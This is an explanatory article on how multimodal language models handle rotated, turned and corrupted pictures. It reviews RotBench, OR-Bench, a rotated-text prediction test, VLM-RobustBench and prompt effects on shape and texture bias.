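An image classifier only picks a label for a picture, while a multimodal language model can answer different questions about it. Researchers can therefore test the model on things a classifier never reports, such as whether a photograph is upside down. However, rewording a question can change the answer, and failures are harder to explain because the fault may lie in the part that processes the picture or the part that produces the words.

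### From picture to words

In most open models, as Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, the image network is a vision encoder trained like CLIP, and a small network called the projector converts its output for each patch into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches Z and the question Q together, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

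p(answer) = p(a₁ | Z, Q) × p(a₂ | a₁, Z, Q) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, Z, Q) × …

Each token depends on the picture, the question and the tokens before it.

Training usually has two stages. Developers first adjust only the projector, using pictures paired with text. They then train the projector and the language model on questions with written answers, and typically leave the encoder unchanged. In both stages, the training signal comes only from the words the model should have produced. Captions rarely mention which way up a photograph is, so this training probably does little to make the model keep track of orientation.

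### Which way up is the picture?

Success at naming rotated objects is weak evidence that a model can report their orientation, and vice versa. To name a bus, a model has to give the same answer at every angle, but to report the bus's orientation, it has to give different answers. Gemini 1.5 chose between two names for objects in unusual poses about as well as people did, but that test did not measure whether it could identify the poses.

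In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. They cropped every photograph to a square so that its shape would not reveal the rotation, and shuffled the order of the four options. The benchmark has a set of 300 photographs and a set of 50, with 25 in both. The smaller set contains photographs whose orientation is less obvious, such as one of a blank projector screen on a patio, where the couches behind the screen show which way is up.

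Three computer science students, one of them an author, answered the questions for the smaller set. Their answers also helped to select the set, because any photograph that two of them got wrong was removed. Only two photographs were removed this way, so the selection hardly affects the students' score.

| Accuracy on the 50 photographs (%) | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
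| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Molmo got every upright picture right and every rotated picture wrong, as a model would if it always answered "0°". A high score on upright pictures therefore doesn't show that a model can detect rotation. The scores at 180° are better evidence, and they vary widely.

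If a model always noticed that a picture was on its side but guessed the direction, its scores at 90° and 270° would add up to about 100. GPT-5 is the only model to reach exactly 100. The human total is 196.

When Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only sideways pictures from the larger set and asked which way they were rotated, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of the 600 and was right about half the time. GPT-5 did better on the smaller set, getting 78 of 100 right. GPT-5's lower scores in the table must therefore come partly from mistaking sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

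Estimating arbitrary angles was even harder. GPT-4o was off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen2.5-VL by 89, compared with 90 for random guessing.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe their successors.

### Reasoning, grids and votes

Asking a model to reason step by step mostly shifted its errors from images rotated 90° to images rotated 270°. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90° and fell from 19% to 3% at 270°. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved at 90° and got worse at 270°. In one example, GPT-4o chose between "90 degrees counter-clockwise" and "270 degrees clockwise" as if they were different rotations.

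Niu and colleagues also gave the models captions, depth maps, object outlines, and lists of which object was above or beside which. None of these helped consistently. When a picture was turned on its side, "above" should have become "left" or "right", but about a third of the relations GPT-4o had listed for the upright picture also appeared in its list for the turned one. The lists may have described how such scenes usually look rather than what the picture showed.

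Another aid, the rotation grid, shows the picture alongside three rotated copies, and it helped the two reasoning models that received it. When told to start from the most familiar-looking copy and work out the angle from there, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% at 90° and 74% at 270°, well above what it could score by guessing the direction. With a plain grid, o3 reached 81% at 270° but fell to 23% at 90°. Weaker models mostly did worse with a grid. The prompt printed in the paper mistakenly describes two of the four copies as rotated by 270°, which may have caused some of their errors.

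Voting worked better for GPT-4o. The program rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks about each version separately, subtracts the added rotation from each answer, and takes the most common result. Suppose the picture has been rotated by 270°, and the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but calls every sideways picture "90°". Its four answers are 90°, 0°, 90° and 180°, which become 90°, 270°, 270° and 270° after the subtraction, so the vote gives the correct angle.

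| Added turn | Total turn | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

(Angles wrap around at 360°, so 90° − 180° = 270°.)

The correct answer gets three of the four votes, even though the model cannot tell left from right. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at all four positions, and Qwen2.5-VL scored between 52% and 56%. The method needs four runs per picture and works only when the possible angles are known in advance.

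Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on the task itself, using 1,000 rotated COCO photographs, with mixed results. Its accuracy at 180° rose from 5% to about 80%, but at 90° and 270°, every gain at one angle was matched by a loss at the other. They suggest that the vision encoder may not represent the difference between these two rotations well enough. They used a lightweight form of training that adds a small number of parameters to the model, so more thorough training might still succeed. Researchers have trained CNNs specifically to estimate the rotation of photographs since at least 2015.

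### Turned, but how far?

An object can also turn while the camera and the picture stay level. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge such turns. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, uses photographs of products on a turntable, taken every five degrees. They removed objects that look similar from several sides, which left 73, and made 2,109 questions about the rest. Most questions show two views of one object and ask about the turn between them.

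| Accuracy (%) | Has it turned? | Less than, exactly or more than 90°? | Small, medium or large turn? | Exact angle, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 40.3 | 53.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.2 | 37.4 | 32.1 | 22.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.5 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 11.1 |
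| Average of 12 models | 87.8 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 21.7 |

Guessing would give 33.3% in the second and third columns and 11.1% in the last. Most models can tell that an object has turned, but they are little better than chance at judging how far. GPT-5.4, the newest of the twelve, is the only one clearly above chance at judging small, medium and large turns, though it scores 36 points below people.

People also find the exact-angle questions hard, but their wrong answers are usually close, such as 45 degrees instead of 30. Three open models that Wang, Cai and colleagues examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees as at least 92% of their answers, although the nine possible angles were equally common. The models mostly answered "90°" for anything that had turned, which rounding does not explain, because a model that rounded would answer "0°" for a turn of 30 degrees.

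A model that answered "0°" for unturned objects and "90°" for all others would be right for two of the nine angles, or 22.2%. Four of the twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini, have exactly this score. When the researchers removed the pictures from the questions, the three open models were just as biased toward the same round numbers, so the bias comes from the language side of the models.

### Lost in the encoder or ignored later?

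Wang, Cai and colleagues tested whether the encoder's features contained information about the angle. They subtracted the features for one view from those for the other and trained a linear classifier on the sizes of the differences. They then tested the classifier on new objects, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored about 98 at detecting a turn, 28 to 30 at judging whether a turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 at identifying the exact angle.

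The encoders therefore keep some information about the size of a turn, but much less than people seem to have. The models also don't use all of it. Another linear classifier, trained on the language model's internal state just before it answers, scored 17 to 19 points higher than the model's own answers at judging small, medium and large turns.

This comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of the task, while the model received only a question. Part of the gap may exist because the classifier learned where "medium" begins. But Wang, Cai and colleagues report that the gap remained when they trained the classifier on pictures from another collection, and that it also appeared in the questions about 90 degrees.

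To use this information, they added a small network, RotationCue, that reads the rotation from an early layer of the encoder and passes it to the language model as text. The encoder and language model do not change. RotationCue raised the average scores of three open models across all eight OR-Bench tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B overtook GPT-5.4, which averages 54.4%, but remained more than 20 points below people, who average 81.8%.

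### Predicting the turned picture

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a string of characters and asked what the string would become if the picture were rotated by 180 degrees. For example, 68 becomes 89, because each character turns upside down and the order reverses. The test has 342 strings of one to five characters.

| Accuracy (%) | Reads the original | Reads the turned version | Predicts the turned version |
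|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.2 | 89.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.7 | 24.0 | 0.3 |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the best prediction score of the nine open models tested. Telling models to make the change step by step, or not to copy the original string, did not consistently help.

The high scores for the turned version show that the models could read both the starting string and the correct answer. They do not show that the models can read upside-down text, because the strings contain only characters that still look like ordinary characters when turned. A turned 68, for example, looks like 89. Most people would also need a moment to turn a five-character string in their heads, so a human score would make the results easier to judge.

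The models also did badly when they received the string as text instead of a picture, particularly when it had several characters. Their difficulty therefore lies at least partly in carrying out the change, which the language model does. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal state before the answer could come close to the state the model has when it reads the turned version, but the model still tended to produce the original string.

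A second test used 68 pictures that show something else when upside down. Qwen3.5-VL-9B described 57% of the upside-down pictures correctly when shown them, but only 25% when it had to predict them from the originals. When the models had to pick the upside-down version from four candidates, none did noticeably better than guessing. This is a more visual failure, because the models were shown the correct picture. The test set is too small to compare one model with another.

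### Corrupted pictures and multiple-choice questions

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) meas ­ures how image changes affect models' answers to questions about pictures. It uses 42 changes at low, medium and high strength and seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for 133 settings in total. The main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It includes no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how the largest commercial systems would do.

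The questions came from two collections. Those in MMBench are mainly about what a picture shows, while those in MMMU-Pro are exam-style questions in subjects such as economics and pharmacy. Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without the pictures. Average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models answered about 36% of the questions correctly even with clean pictures. MMMU-Pro is therefore a poor test of how corrupted pictures affect models, because even clean pictures improve accuracy so little.

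They express each loss as a share of what the picture contributes:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on changed pictures) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without pictures).

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions with clean pictures and 42.0% without any. Its worst setting cost it 30.2 points. The relative error is 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%, so this change removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of having a picture. (The measure has the same name as the one for ImageNet-C but a different definition.)

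| Accuracy lost on MMBench (points) | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture ("upsample") | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Solarizing (inverting bright areas) | 5.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
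| Frosted glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

(Each figure is the average for three models.)

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 9.0% for the largest InternVL model. Reasoning did not help much either. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on average when it answered directly and 3.2 when it reasoned step by step. Robustness may also be largely separate from general ability. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated across 14 corruptions.

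### Do spatial changes hurt most?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They argue that changes in geometry or resolution disturb the contents of the patches that the encoder learned to recognise, while noise, compression and brightness changes leave the arrangement intact. In 58 cases, one of the nine models lost more than 10 points on MMBench, and 38 of these cases involved changes in geometry or resolution.

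Enlarging and elastic stretching clearly did the most damage at high strength in every model. The evidence for the general claim is weaker because the strengths of the different corruptions are not comparable. The strongest Gaussian noise in this benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.10, about a quarter of the strongest in ImageNet-C. The heaviest JPEG compression has a quality setting of 20, and even the CNNs that Dodge and Karam tested in 2016 lost accuracy only at settings below about 10. Compression may therefore have caused only tiny losses because it was mild.

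The 30-point loss from enlarging pictures is also hard to interpret. Enlarging removes nothing from a picture, and a model would normally shrink it again before processing it. The paper attributes the loss to artefacts of the enlargement, but it gives only the scale factor, which is 6 at high strength. If the program also cropped the enlarged picture to its original size, most of the scene would have disappeared, which could explain the loss.

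Not all spatial changes did much harm. On MMBench, rotations of up to 30 degrees, slanting and changes of perspective were not among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models, at any strength. Some colour changes were worse. Solarizing ranked near the top for harm, and inverting all colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on average.

Flipping the picture vertically lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely on pictures being upright, which agrees with the *RotBench* results. But they kept the original answers for the flipped pictures. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong. Part of the loss therefore comes from the scoring, though nobody has measured how much. Flipping also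 makes writing in the picture harder to read.

Darkening gives the best support for the claim about brightness. At high strength it leaves only a tenth of the original brightness, which looks drastic to a person, yet it cost only 1.6 points on average. (A separate breakdown gives 4.0 points for the Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with that average but is still a small loss.)

### Stronger is not always worse

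The strength labels were poor predictors of how much scores fell. Frosted glass blur at low strength lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than most other changes did at high strength. ImageNet-C's severity levels have the same problem.

More surprisingly, frosted glass blur did less harm as it got stronger in both families in the table. This corruption usually swaps neighbouring pixels and blurs the picture, but the paper lists only the amount of blur as a setting. If the swapping stays the same at every strength, a stronger blur would smooth over the scrambled pixels, which might make the "high" version easier to recognise.

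For each model and each change, Saxena and colleagues checked whether the loss ever shrank as the change got stronger. Such reversals occurred in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These figures probably overstate the problem, because many changes had almost no effect and a reversal counts even if it comes from a single question out of 869 on MMBench or 532 on MMMU-Pro. Large, consistent reversals like the one for frosted glass blur are better evidence.

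The repairs that Saxena and colleagues recommend are familiar from image classifiers, mainly training on stretched, flipped, resized and blurred pictures. Parikh and colleagues propose to damage the encoder's output instead. During training, their program picks some of the converted patches and mixes noise into them:

damaged patch = (1 − τ) × patch + τ × noise,

where τ is a random number that sets the strength. It replaces other patches entirely with a placeholder. The important parts of the picture mostly get noise, because the model could hardly reconstruct them if they were missing altogether. The language model has to recover the original features in one of its middle layers while it learns to answer questions, so it gets a direct signal about the picture as well as the usual one about words. Parikh and colleagues report higher accuracy and smaller losses under noise, blur, weather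 and digital corruptions for three open models, with no extra computation once training is over.

### Asking for the shape or the texture

The prompt can change whether a multimodal language model favors shape or texture, whereas a classifier's preference is fixed once training ends. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested the effect of the prompt by asking models to classify pictures with neutral prompts and with prompts that directed them to shape or texture.

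The prompts changed the shape bias without changing accuracy much. Prompting for shape often gave about the same results as a neutral prompt, while prompting for texture changed the answers more. The models therefore seem to favour shape by default but can also report some of the texture.

Replacing "shape" or "texture" with a synonym also had an effect, though the results for "texture" varied more. Some of its synonyms, such as "taste" and "feeling", have nothing to do with how a surface looks. The researchers also used a program to generate prompts. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts raised texture bias more than the handwritten ones did, and raised shape bias about as much.

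Changing only the prompt leaves the picture and the encoder the same, so the encoder must pass on information about both shape and texture, and the language model must influence which one determines the answer. A shape-bias figure for a multimodal model therefore means little without the wording of the question. However, a prompt cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

Kim and colleagues found small shapes outlined in the textures of cue-conflict pictures, so a model asked for the texture may still base its answer on one of these shapes.
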